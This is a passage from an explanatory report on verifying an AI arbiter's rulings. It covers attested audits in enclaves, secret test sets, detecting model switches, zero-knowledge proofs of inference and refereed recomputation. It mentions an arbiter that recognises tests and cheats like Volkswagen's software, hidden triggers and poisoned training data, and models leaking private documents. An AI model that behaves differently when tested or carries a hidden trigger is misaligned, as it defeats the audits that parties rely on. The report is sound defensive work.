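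*Attestable Audit* (2026) traces this problem to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, and says that a fingerprint of a closed program only identifies it. The supplier learns that "something with this digest" is running, but nothing about what the program does. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about hashes of model weights. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) concludes that full attestation is impractical, and sometimes impossible, unless the model and the surrounding software are open.

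The black-box test does not fully solve the problem, because the operator ran it on its own computers after committing to a file. The score applies to whichever program answered, and the parties have only the operator's word that this program was the committed file.

Running the test inside an enclave as well solves this. The hardware that fingerprints the arbiter also signs the arbiter's test score, so the supplier can learn, without seeing the program, that the one with fingerprint *h* missed no breaches in 600 cases. The supplier needs the score because knowing which system ran does not show that it rules well.

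### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of this arrangement, with an auditor in the role that the buyer and supplier would share. The enclave starts from a published base program, which anyone can inspect and rebuild, and attests to that program and a new public key. The model's owner and the auditor each check the attestation. The owner then sends the model, and the auditor sends the test cases and scoring code, all encrypted with the key. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single result. It signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the scoring code and the cases, and publishes it in a public log.

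When the model goes into use, a second enclave fetches the statement from the log. It fingerprints the model the owner loads and shuts down if the fingerprint differs from the one in the statement. A user who submits a question gets the answer and a signed statement that connects the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model with published weights, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Memory was limited, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared the enclave with ordinary processors and with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs such models.

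| | Enclave, compressed model | Four ordinary cores, compressed model | Eight ordinary cores, compressed model | GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions right | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Quality of summaries (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

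At 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, a 300-word ruling would take more than three minutes to write. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but its table shows that ratio for four ordinary cores without an enclave. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

Most of that slowdown comes from using ordinary processors, and newer hardware largely avoids it. Some of Nvidia's GPUs now have a protected mode, and Allen and colleagues report that it slows a model of this size by less than 7%. Shumailov and colleagues caution that the H100 and H200, two GPUs with this mode, lack the protection for data in memory that ordinary processors provide, so the parties would depend more on whoever has custody of the machine.

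The prototype's design also lets an owner audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. An enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one, and users accept the audit as an approximation. The buyer and the supplier should reject this approximation and require the tested file to be exactly the one used to decide disputes. The two versions differed by more than seven percentage points on the knowledge questions, while the contract limits missed breaches to 0.5%.

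An attested test would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Its cars ran the same software in the laboratory as on the road, so the fingerprints would have matched. An arbiter that recognises tests could cheat in the same way inside an enclave, so the parties still need to plant test cases among the real ones.

*Attestable Audit*, a separate paper despite the similar title, applies the idea to source code. It builds on an earlier technique, the attestable build, in which an enclave translates source code into a running program and signs a statement that the program came from that code. Another enclave examines the same source code with automatic tools and signs the results. Together, the two statements connect the program in use to facts about source code that the parties never see. In the paper's demonstration, a tool called Bandit ran inside an Intel enclave and scanned a Python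 script for security faults.

This could help with the ordinary code around a neural network, where an automatic tool might catch a fault like the Alcotest's overflow. However, a tool finds only the kinds of fault it is designed to detect, so Bandit would miss an error such as the arbiter treating noon as 12.15.

### Keeping the test cases secret from the operator

In the tests described so far, the operator saw the case files, though not the reference answers. After one test, it could study the files and tune the next version to them, so the parties would need new cases for each test. This has become a serious problem in AI research. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to the company behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by submitting it to those models. The survey counted about 4.7 million leaked items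 from 263 tests.

Rajore and colleagues built a system called TRUCE to keep test cases private. In its enclave setting, the model's owner and the test's owner each encrypt their material with the enclave's public key. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the results, so neither owner sees the other's material.

TRUCE also supports four other arrangements. If the parties trust the operator not to keep the cases, they can send the cases to the operator as usual. If the operator is willing to hand over the model, the owner of the cases can run the test. The two sides can also give the model and the cases to a third party they both trust. If they trust no one, including the chip maker, they can use secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which their computers exchange scrambled messages to compute the result jointly without revealing their inputs.

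| Method, for Llama 2 7B | Time per test item | Data exchanged for 5,153 items |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party, no enclave | 0.0530 seconds | 26 GB |
| Enclave with a protected GPU | 0.0535 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 GB |

The enclave was about 1% slower than an unprotected machine, while the cryptographic method was more than 200 times slower. The cryptographic method also assumes that both sides run the agreed software faithfully, though versions that use more computing resources avoid this assumption.

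If an arbiter fails a test made of secret cases, its operator cannot tell whether the arbiter or the cases were bad. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect a random sample of the cases. If fewer than 95% of the cases were sound, the chance that all 100 cases in a random sample would be sound is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The test's owner commits to every case beforehand, and the enclave checks the commitments before it runs the test, so that the owner cannot show the auditor good cases and use bad ones. In the delivery contract, the panel of arbitrators could inspect the sample or read every case.

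The main benefit for the buyer and the supplier is that they can reuse the same cases. Testing the 0.5% limit took about 2,000 files, and assembling another 2,000 for every new version of the arbiter would be expensive. The cases do slowly become less secret, since each published score reveals a little about them. An operator that could submit a hundred slightly different versions might learn which changes raise the score, so the contract should limit the number of attempts.

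### A model as the neutral third party

An enclave can also keep data private from the operator's own staff, whom the contract's privacy test did not cover. If the supplier encrypts its price list for the enclave, the staff should be unable to read it.

Shumailov and colleagues proposed in January 2025 that a language model in such an environment could act as a trusted third party, an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on the model, its instructions and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must keep no memory of earlier cases, the environment must control all information that enters or leaves, and the model must be good enough for the task.

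One of their examples is very close to arbitration. A landlord wants to know whether a business tenant has damaged the premises, and the tenant does not want to be watched. They agree on a model that examines the day's camera recordings and may output "yes" only if it finds severe damage, so the landlord learns only about the damage.

The paper is a proposal, and Shumailov and colleagues say that several of the necessary features are not yet available. They tested whether a model could check solutions to a simple puzzle, colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that is now old, judged only 35% of the solutions correctly. It did better at writing a program to check them. This suggests a sensible division of work for an arbiter, in which the model reads the arrival time from a smudged delivery note and ordinary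 code decides whether it is before noon.

They also suggest that a public model could inspect private code during attestation and report whether it breaks the user's conditions. They call this a "soft guarantee", because it is only as reliable as the model's reading of the code.

Duddu and He built a working version of the environment in 2026, using an Intel processor and one of Nvidia's protected GPUs. They tried it on three tasks, none of which involved deciding a dispute: answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and searching a private database.

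Duddu and He found that an enclave alone did not keep the documents private, because the model could reveal them in its answers. When asked questions designed to extract private details from a document, unprotected models repeated those details in 57% to 100% of their answers. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and added another model to check each answer before release. Together, these measures reduced the figure to about 1%. The training lowered scores on general knowledge and reasoning questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The check took 8.6 seconds, compared with two or three seconds to produce the answer.

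An arbiter whose only output is "breach" or "no breach" can leak little of a price list. If it also gives written reasons, a party could try to phrase its submissions so that the reasons disclose the other side's documents, and the operator would need defences against this. Duddu and He dealt with only some side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. They made every answer take the same time whatever its length, and in the database task the model read every record in a fixed order so that an observer could not tell which records it needed. They did not address side channels in the protected hardware itself.

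### Detecting a switch through the interface alone

If the operator refuses to use an enclave, the parties can still compare the live arbiter with a copy of the tested version that a neutral expert keeps. They submit the same cases to both and count how many rulings differ. If the arbiter is built on a model with published weights, the expert can download the model and needs only the surrounding program from the operator.

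A few differences can occur even when the two systems are the same. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and Allen and colleagues explain that a model's results can vary slightly with hardware, software and the order in which the chip adds numbers. The expert should therefore first run the reference copy twice, on the same kind of hardware as the operator's, to see how often the results differ between runs.

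Suppose that it does so in 1% of cases, and that a cheaper arbiter would disagree with it in 5%. In a comparison of 200 cases, the parties should expect about two differences if the operator is honest and ten if it has switched. If they raise the alarm at six, they will accuse an honest operator less than 2% of the time and catch a switch about 94% of the time. Smaller or rarer changes take many more cases to detect with the same reliability:

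| What the operator does | Rulings that differ from the reference copy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the arbiter with one that disagrees in 5% of cases | 5% | 200 |
| Replaces it with one that disagrees in 2% of cases | 2% | About 2,000 |
| Sends one case in ten to the arbiter that disagrees in 5% | 1.4% | More than 9,000 |

The last of these would require nearly a year's disputes.

If the arbiter's rulings vary from run to run, the parties can also compare how often the reference copy and the live arbiter give each ruling. For example, if the reference copy finds a breach in a borderline packing dispute 70% of the time and the live arbiter does so only 50% of the time, submitting the dispute about 120 times to each will usually reveal the difference. Clear cases are much less useful, because almost any competent arbiter will rule the same way on them.

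The figures from Attestable Audits show how much the choice of questions matters. Suppose a provider had advertised the full Llama model but served the compressed one. On the knowledge questions, the full model scored 58.9% and the compressed one 51.4%, a gap that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time with 500 questions each. On toxic answers, the two scored 2.6% and 2.4%, too close to tell them apart. The compressed model's knowledge score also varied from 48.6% to 52.6% across three runs, so a tester who expected identical scores would have accused an honest provider.

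These comparisons fail if the operator can recognise the test cases and send them to the tested arbiter. The best defence is for the expert to draw a random sample of last month's real disputes, run them through the reference copy, and compare the results with the rulings the operator already issued. The operator could not have known which disputes the expert would draw, so it could not have treated them differently. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem implies that a deliberately hidden trigger can still escape detection.

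If the arbiter depends on another company's model, there may be no reference copy. The parties can then only keep the rulings from the day of the test and resubmit some of the same cases each month. This will reveal large changes unless the operator has stored the old rulings and returns them.

### Updating the arbiter

The operator will eventually want to change the arbiter, to correct an error or to use a better model. The contract should define the arbiter to include anything that can alter a ruling. This covers the program, the weights, the written instructions to the model and settings such as how much randomness it uses. Changing one sentence of the instructions could affect thousands of rulings, even if the weights stay the same.

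A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. The operator commits to the new version and tells the parties what it has changed and why. Two weeks' notice, as in professional tennis, would give them time to object.
2. An enclave runs the secret test on the new version and signs the result together with the new fingerprint.
3. The enclave also compares the old and new versions' rulings on the same cases, and reports how many changed and in whose favour.
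4. If the new version passes, the parties add its fingerprint to the list they accept, with a starting date. Until then, the old version continues to rule.

The comparison in the third step is necessary because two versions can both pass and still treat the parties differently. Suppose 16 of 2,000 rulings change, 14 in the buyer's favour and two in the supplier's. The error rates might stay within their ceilings, but at this rate the buyer would win about 60 more disputes a year, worth about £300,000. Some of the changes may correct old mistakes, so the panel should look at all 16.

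In the Attestable Audits design, the enclave shuts down if the operator loads a model without a matching audit, which helps enforce the procedure. The parties must also check the fingerprint of the enclave's base program, because an operator able to replace that program could remove this safeguard. Each ruling should carry the fingerprint of the version that made it, much as the New Jersey court required the Alcotest to print its version number on every report.

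Not every new fingerprint needs the full procedure. A security fix to the firmware changes the measurements but should not change any rulings. The enclave can confirm this by rerunning the old cases, and the parties can approve the fix within a day if the rulings stay the same.

The contract also has to specify which version decides a dispute already under way. The safest choice is the version in use when the party filed the claim, because otherwise the operator could time an update to favour one side. If that version has a fault too serious to leave running, the operator should stop it at once, and the money should stay in escrow until a new version passes the test or a human arbitrator decides the case.

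## Proving how a single ruling was computed

Attestation ties a ruling to the tested program only if the parties trust the chip maker and whoever has custody of the machine. If they would rather not, the operator can give them a mathematical proof of how it computed the ruling, or several hosts can compute the ruling separately, with a referee to settle any disagreement. Either method can show that the committed system produced the ruling from the submitted evidence, but not that the ruling is right.

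### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant can prove that her income is below the limit without disclosing the amount.

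The proof has to be about one particular number, because anybody can think of a number below 30,000. If the tax office has signed a commitment to the applicant's income, she can prove that she knows a number that matches the commitment and is below 30,000.

The three-colour puzzle from the previous section shows how someone can prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it. The operator claims it can colour a network of 20 points and 40 connections so that no two connected points match. The supplier wants proof, but the operator wants to keep its solution secret.

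1. The operator swaps the three colours at random, so that all the red points might become blue, for example. It then publishes a separate commitment to each point's colour.
2. The supplier picks one of the 40 connections at random.
3. The operator opens the commitments for the two points at its ends, and the supplier checks that the colours differ.

If the operator has no solution, at least one connection joins two points of the same colour, and the supplier has at least a 1 in 40 chance of picking such a connection in each round. The operator's chance of passing all 400 rounds is therefore at most (39/40)⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000. The supplier learns nothing about the solution, because the operator shuffles the colours before each round and then reveals only two different ones.

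In principle, a programmer could translate any computation into a puzzle like this, with a solution only if the computation is correct. For a neural network the puzzle would be far too large, so practical systems use algebra instead. They write the computation as a list of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for steps that don't fit this form, and combine the resulting equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points, so a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. With 2¹²⁴ possible points, a false polynomial of degree one million would pass less than once in 10³¹ checks.

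The points can come from a hash of everything the operator has committed to so far, instead of from the supplier. The operator cannot predict this hash before it commits. It can then produce the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it years later.

### The statement the operator has to prove

Let *W* be the arbiter's weights, *c* their published fingerprint, *x* the evidence and *y* the ruling. If *f* is the calculation that the model performs with its weights, the operator proves that it knows a *W* for which

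Hash(*W*) = *c* and *f*(*W*, *x*) = *y*.

To check the computation, the supplier needs only the model's fingerprint *c*, the evidence *x*, the ruling *y* and the proof. If the proof is valid and *c* matches the fingerprint of the model that passed the test, the supplier knows that the tested model gave this ruling on this evidence. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that checking a proof usually takes much less computing than producing it.

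In a delivery dispute, *x* includes documents that one party wants to hide from the other. The parties can publish a fingerprint of each document they submit, and the operator then proves that it applied the model to documents with those fingerprints. The supplier can confirm that its gate receipt was part of the evidence without seeing the buyer's files, and the operator can't omit the receipt undetected.

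The statement being proved, like the contract's definition of the arbiter, has to include everything that could change the ruling. If a separate program turns scanned delivery notes into text, and the proof starts from that text, the operator could first change 12.40 to 11.40 in it.

### Early results

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to support claims about test scores. A company proves each of its model's answers to a test and publishes the proofs with the fingerprint of the weights. Later, it can prove that an answer to a customer came from weights with the same fingerprint. For the buyer and the supplier, this could replace a test inside an enclave. South and colleagues' software accepts most ordinary types of model, but the cost rose steeply with the amount of calculation:

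| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Part of an image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| nanoGPT, a very small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds |

The language model took the longest despite having fewer parameters than the image generator, because it performs more operations for each output. Producing its proofs also required a 219 GB file. Each proof covered a single token, so proving a 400-token ruling one token at a time would have taken about 13 days, although several machines could have shared the work.

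*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and proves that training on this data produced the committed weights. The main test used MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network with roughly 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

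The developer can then prove facts about the hidden data. For $108, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could check whether any image in a training set of about 1,000 resembled a copyright holder's work. An operator could use the same method to show that it hadn't trained its arbiter on the parties' test cases. A proof of training would also make it much harder to write a hidden trigger into the weights afterwards. But it would not expose a trigger that somebody planted through the training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data.

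ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture, meaning the kinds of layers it has and how they connect. South and colleagues' proofs also reveal the general type of model. In *NanoZK* (2026), the proof for each part of a language model is between 3.2 and 3.7 kB however wide the model is, so the proof's size reveals nothing more about the design. The buyer and the supplier have little reason to care, but the operator might not want competitors to know how its arbiter is built.

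### Large language models by late 2026

For several years these proofs were too slow for useful language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds.

By November 2026, researchers could prove the output of much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on 4,096 tokens (about 3,000 words) in 92.5 seconds. The proof used one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. Proving took between 41 and 50 times as long as running the model. Proving a run on 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, so 10,000 disputes of that length would keep one GPU busy for 46 days and cost about $2,750 at the same GPU price.

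However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The delivery contract would produce that many in two years. The proofs are also large, at about 141 MB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models with published weights and for checkers, such as auditors, who can handle proofs of this size.

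FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove the computations of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion per token. Working in batches on one GPU, it takes about nine seconds per 1,024-token passage. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary installation needs to read the same text. Anthropic used a computer to check the mathematical proof that the method is sound but only tested the programs that implement it, so a programming error could still let a false proof through.

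By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the model's most likely next token. This would be enough for an arbiter that answers "breach" or "no breach" with one token. But an input of 1,024 tokens holds only about 750 words, so somebody would have to condense most case files first, and that person could influence the ruling.

Sable and FlashProve both prove computations by a slightly modified version of the model that companies normally run. The modified version uses only whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences between machines and gives every step exactly one correct result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The contract allows missed breaches in only 0.5% of cases, so the parties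 should test the whole-number version and use it for every ruling. An operator that ruled with the original and used the whole-number version only for proofs would sometimes be unable to prove an honest ruling.

Song proposes to avoid this mismatch by checking random samples of the original calculation and allowing for rounding in each. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the output tokens, and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it is a poor safeguard for an arbiter, because a bribed operator would need to change only one word. Song says that the method does not protect against small changes to the output once the provider has done the full calculation.

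### Proving only some of the rulings

The operator can announce a ruling before it finishes the proof. South and colleagues suggest a "predict, then prove" approach, in which the customer gets the answer at once and the proof later. This would work for a finding of breach, because the money then stays in escrow for a month. After a finding of no breach, the money leaves immediately, so the proof would have to come first.

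Proving every ruling might be too expensive if the arbiter does a lot of work on each file. In the earlier example, a careful reading cost £4 in computing. If a proof took 41 to 50 times as much computing, it would cost £164 to £200, and 10,000 proofs a year would cost up to £2 million. South and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement in which customers challenge the provider to prove individual answers of their choice.

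Suppose that the operator secretly uses a cheaper arbiter that disagrees with the tested one in 5% of cases. A challenge exposes the switch only if the two disagree about that case. If they agree, the operator can run the tested arbiter afterwards and prove the same ruling. The chance that 90 random challenges expose the switch is therefore

1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%.

These proofs would cost at most £18,000. An operator that had used the committed whole-number model could always prove its rulings, so a single failure to prove a ruling is conclusive, unlike a single difference from a reference copy.

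The parties should choose which rulings to challenge only after the operator has issued them. Each party should also be able to challenge any ruling it lost, since random challenges would probably miss a single bribed ruling. To discourage frivolous challenges, the contract could make the challenger pay for the proof if the operator produces it.

### Refereed recomputation

Most of the computing time for a proof goes into proving the steps, since committing to them is fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that its method committed to every intermediate result of a run in 5.8 milliseconds. Refereed recomputation, which computer scientists call refereed delegation, needs only such commitments and a second computer to repeat the work.

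Two hosts run the same program from the same starting state, which contains the committed weights and the evidence. After each step, a host can compute a fingerprint of everything in the program's memory. If the hosts' final fingerprints match, the ruling stands. If not, the hosts search for the first step where their fingerprints differ, halving the range each time.

Suppose a ruling takes 2³⁰ steps, or about 1.07 billion, and one host miscalculates step 700,000,000. The hosts first compare their fingerprints at the halfway point. If these match, the first difference must come later; otherwise, it must be in the first half.

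| Round | Step after which the hosts compare | Fingerprints | Steps left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 536,870,912 | Same | 536,870,912 |
| 2 | 805,306,368 | Different | 268,435,456 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | Same | 134,217,728 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | Same | 1 |

After 30 rounds, the hosts agree about the state before step 700,000,000 and disagree about the state after it. The referee carries out this one step, which may be a single multiplication, and rejects the host that got it wrong. A host that doesn't answer in time also loses.

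The referee can check a stored number without a copy of the whole memory if the hosts build each fingerprint as a Merkle tree. They hash the stored numbers in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains. To prove that a number was among a billion others, a host supplies the number and about 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

One honest host is enough because its fingerprints are correct at every step. If the other host reports a false result, its final fingerprint will differ, and the search will end at a step that host got wrong. One honest host among ten is also enough, since the referee can eliminate the nine dishonest hosts one at a time. But if all the hosts report the same false ruling, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. The buyer and the supplier should therefore each choose one host, so that neither host would gain by helping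 the other cheat.

A host might skip the calculation and copy the other's result. To prevent this, each host should commit to its final fingerprint before it sees the other's. A host that hasn't done the calculation could guess the ruling, which has only two possible values, but not the fingerprint of the whole memory.

This method costs much less than a proof. At £4 a file, a second reading of all 10,000 files costs £40,000 a year. However, some secrecy is lost. The parties never see the model, but both hosts must hold a full copy of it and read the evidence. The operator therefore has to trust two other companies with its weights or act as one of the hosts itself. Song argues that refereed delegation does not suit a company that keeps its model closed and serves the general public. A contract between two companies is an easier case, because they can name the hosts and bind them to confidentiality.

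Honest hosts must also get exactly the same results, down to the last bit. Computers often break this condition when they round. In a common format for decimals, a computer cannot distinguish 100,000,001 from 100,000,000. It therefore calculates

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Two honest hosts whose chips add the same numbers in different orders could end up in a dispute, and the referee would wrongly reject one of them. The hosts can avoid this by fixing the order of every calculation or, like Sable, by using only whole numbers.

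### Verde and Judge

The company Gensyn has built Verde, a refereed system for machine learning, and an automated judge that runs on it. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* explains that Verde searches for the first operation in the model where the hosts' results differ. An operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, is larger than a single machine instruction, so the search takes fewer rounds, but the referee has more to calculate at the end and may see more of the weights.

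Judge uses AI models to evaluate answers and decide outcomes. In its first application, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while evidence appears step by step, and Judge then decides which answer was right. Earlier correct bets pay more. Gensyn says the same approach could extend to dispute resolution.

Gensyn also claims that its software produces bit-for-bit identical results on different devices because it fixes the order of the calculations. The announcement gives no measurements of this, or of speed or cost. The search by halves follows from logic, but reproducibility depends on real chips and software, so it needs testing. The buyer and the supplier could test it by having both hosts run 1,000 old files. If all the fingerprints match, they can be 95% confident that honest hosts would disagree in less than about 0.3% of similar cases.

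### Accounting for secret court orders

Commitments and proofs can also show that people followed a rule when the records of their actions are secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system for surveillance orders in American federal courts. Judges order technology companies to hand over users' data, and often seal the orders so that suspects don't find out. Many orders stay sealed for years because the court forgets about them. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap running for about a year.

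In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public ledger, a record to which they can add entries but from which nobody can remove them:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the judge's order, for instance that both name the same email address.
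3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers all of it.
4. When the seal expires, the judge opens the commitment and the public can read the order.

A prosecutor with a forged order could not produce the proof in the second step, because no judge would have posted a matching commitment. If even the link between a request and an order is too sensitive to reveal, the agency can prove that the request matches one of last month's orders without identifying it.

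The courts can also publish totals, such as the number of orders against one company, without revealing any judge's own figures. Each judge splits their own figure into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeal courts. The appeal courts' computers then calculate the total jointly. Anyone who obtained only 11 of a judge's shares would learn nothing about that judge's figure.

Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can force people to record what they really did. If an agency and a company agreed to post nothing, the ledger would contain no trace of the surveillance. A judge would have to notice the missing record when the agency tried to use the data as evidence.

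The buyer and the supplier could use the same design to keep their rulings confidential. The operator would post a commitment to each ruling, and the escrow agent would post a proof that each payment matched one. An auditor could then confirm, without reading any of the files, that every payment matched a ruling.

### Linking a proof to a payment

In *zk-agreements*, Liu and Green (2025) link zero-knowledge proofs directly to payment. Their system uses a blockchain (a public record that many computers maintain together) and a smart contract (a program on the blockchain that can hold and pay out money). A buyer and a seller translate their agreement into code, sign it, publish a commitment to it, and lock the purchase price in the smart contract.

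At settlement, an evaluator collects the relevant data and passes it to an enclave, which runs the agreement's code and calculates a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. The smart contract then checks a zero-knowledge proof and divides the money. If the price is £5,000 and the ratio is 0.8, the seller receives £4,000 and the buyer gets £1,000 back. On a laptop, the proof took 2.18 seconds to produce and 0.26 seconds to check.

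The proof is this fast because it covers very little. In Liu and Green's procedure, it shows that the signed agreement is one of those registered on the blockchain, but it does not recalculate the compliance ratio. The parties have to trust the enclave for that, so they still depend on protected hardware. In Liu and Green's main example, a rental deposit, the landlord submits an inspection report and the tenant either accepts or disputes it. If the tenant disputes it, the money stays locked until an arbitrator signs a decision.

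The delivery contract could combine this kind of payment with a proof of the ruling. Before releasing money, the escrow agent would check that the committed arbiter had reached the ruling from documents with the agreed fingerprints. A Sable proof is too large to store on most blockchains, but the escrow agent could check one for a short file in 19 seconds on an ordinary computer.

The buyer and the supplier can choose between proofs and recomputation by comparing what each would cost and whom they would have to trust:

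| | Proof | Refereed recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 41 to 50 times the computing of the ruling itself with Sable; seconds to check | One extra run for each additional host; the referee computes one step of any dispute |
| Secrecy of the model | FlashProve hides the weights; ZkAudit hides them but reveals the architecture; Sable's proofs gradually leak them | Every host holds a full copy; the referee sees the part used in the disputed step |
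| Secrecy of the evidence | The operator sees it; the parties can hide it from each other | Every host sees it; the referee sees the part used in the disputed step |
| What the parties must trust | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | At least one honest host, a competent referee and identical results from honest hosts |

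## Auditing rulings against independent evidence

A valid proof shows that the tested arbiter produced a ruling from the documents it received. The ruling may still be wrong if the arbiter misread the contract or somebody falsified a document. The buyer and the supplier can catch such errors by checking the ruling against independent evidence. If a reliable gate log shows that the lorry arrived at 12.40, after the deadline, a finding that it arrived on time is wrong, whatever program produced it.

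### Checking the answer instead of the program

Many answers are easier to check than to find. Blum and Kannan's *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995) builds on this fact with the program checker, a second program that runs after the first. As *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) summarises the definition, the checker either certifies that the first program is correct, for that particular case only, or declares it faulty.

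Division is a simple example, because multiplying the quotient by the divisor should return the original number. Coe (1994), in *details of FDIV bug in Pentium*, divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on an Intel Pentium processor, multiplied the result by 3,145,727, and got 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. Coe quotes another user, Andreas Kaiser, who tried about 25 billion random divisions and reported that only a few operands gave wrong results. A test of a few thousand random divisions would almost certainly have missed the fault, but multiplying back can expose it whenever it occurs. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, therefore suggested building such checks into hardware and software permanently.

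Some answers need extra information to make them easy to check. Suppose that a program has to sort four arrival times:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 12.40 | 11.15 | 13.05 | 11.50 |
| Output | 11.15 | 11.50 | 12.40 | 13.05 |
| Certificate | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Anyone can see that the sorted times are in order, but with a million entries it would be much harder to see that they are the same times as in the input. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes how the program can help by producing a certificate that gives each time's position in the input. The checker confirms that the times never decrease, that each one matches the input at the stated position, and that no position appears twice. If a faulty program lost 13.05 and repeated 12.40, its output would still be in order, but no certificate for it could pass.

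The checker uses only the input, the output and the certificate, so it works for any sorting program, even if its code is secret. If the program produces a false certificate, the checker rejects it. The checker is also short enough for people to prove it correct. Glesner explains in *Using Program Checking to Ensure the Correctness of Compiler Implementations* that Blum and Kannan wanted the checker to work differently from the program, so that the two would be unlikely to share a bug. They therefore required the checker to run substantially faster than any known way of finding the answer, so it can't simply redo the work.

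The same idea applies to the calculations inside a neural network, which consist largely of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. Suppose a program claims that the product of two matrices *A* and *B*, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, is *C*. The ordinary way to multiply them takes *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' check instead picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones and tests whether

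*A*(*Bt*) = *Ct*,

which takes about 3*n*². If *C* is wrong, *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes, it passes with a probability of at most 1/2. To see why, take a wrong number in column *k* of *C*. Changing the *k*th entry of *t* from zero to one changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of those two values can hide the error. After 20 rounds, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, those 20 rounds take about 1 billion multiplications instead of 69 billion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the check to a product supplied by a language model, whose workings the checker doesn't need to see.

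### Which rulings are easy to check

A ruling can be wrong even if the arbiter's multiplication is correct. To check the ruling itself, the parties need the arbiter to point to evidence that settles the dispute, and for some questions no such evidence exists.

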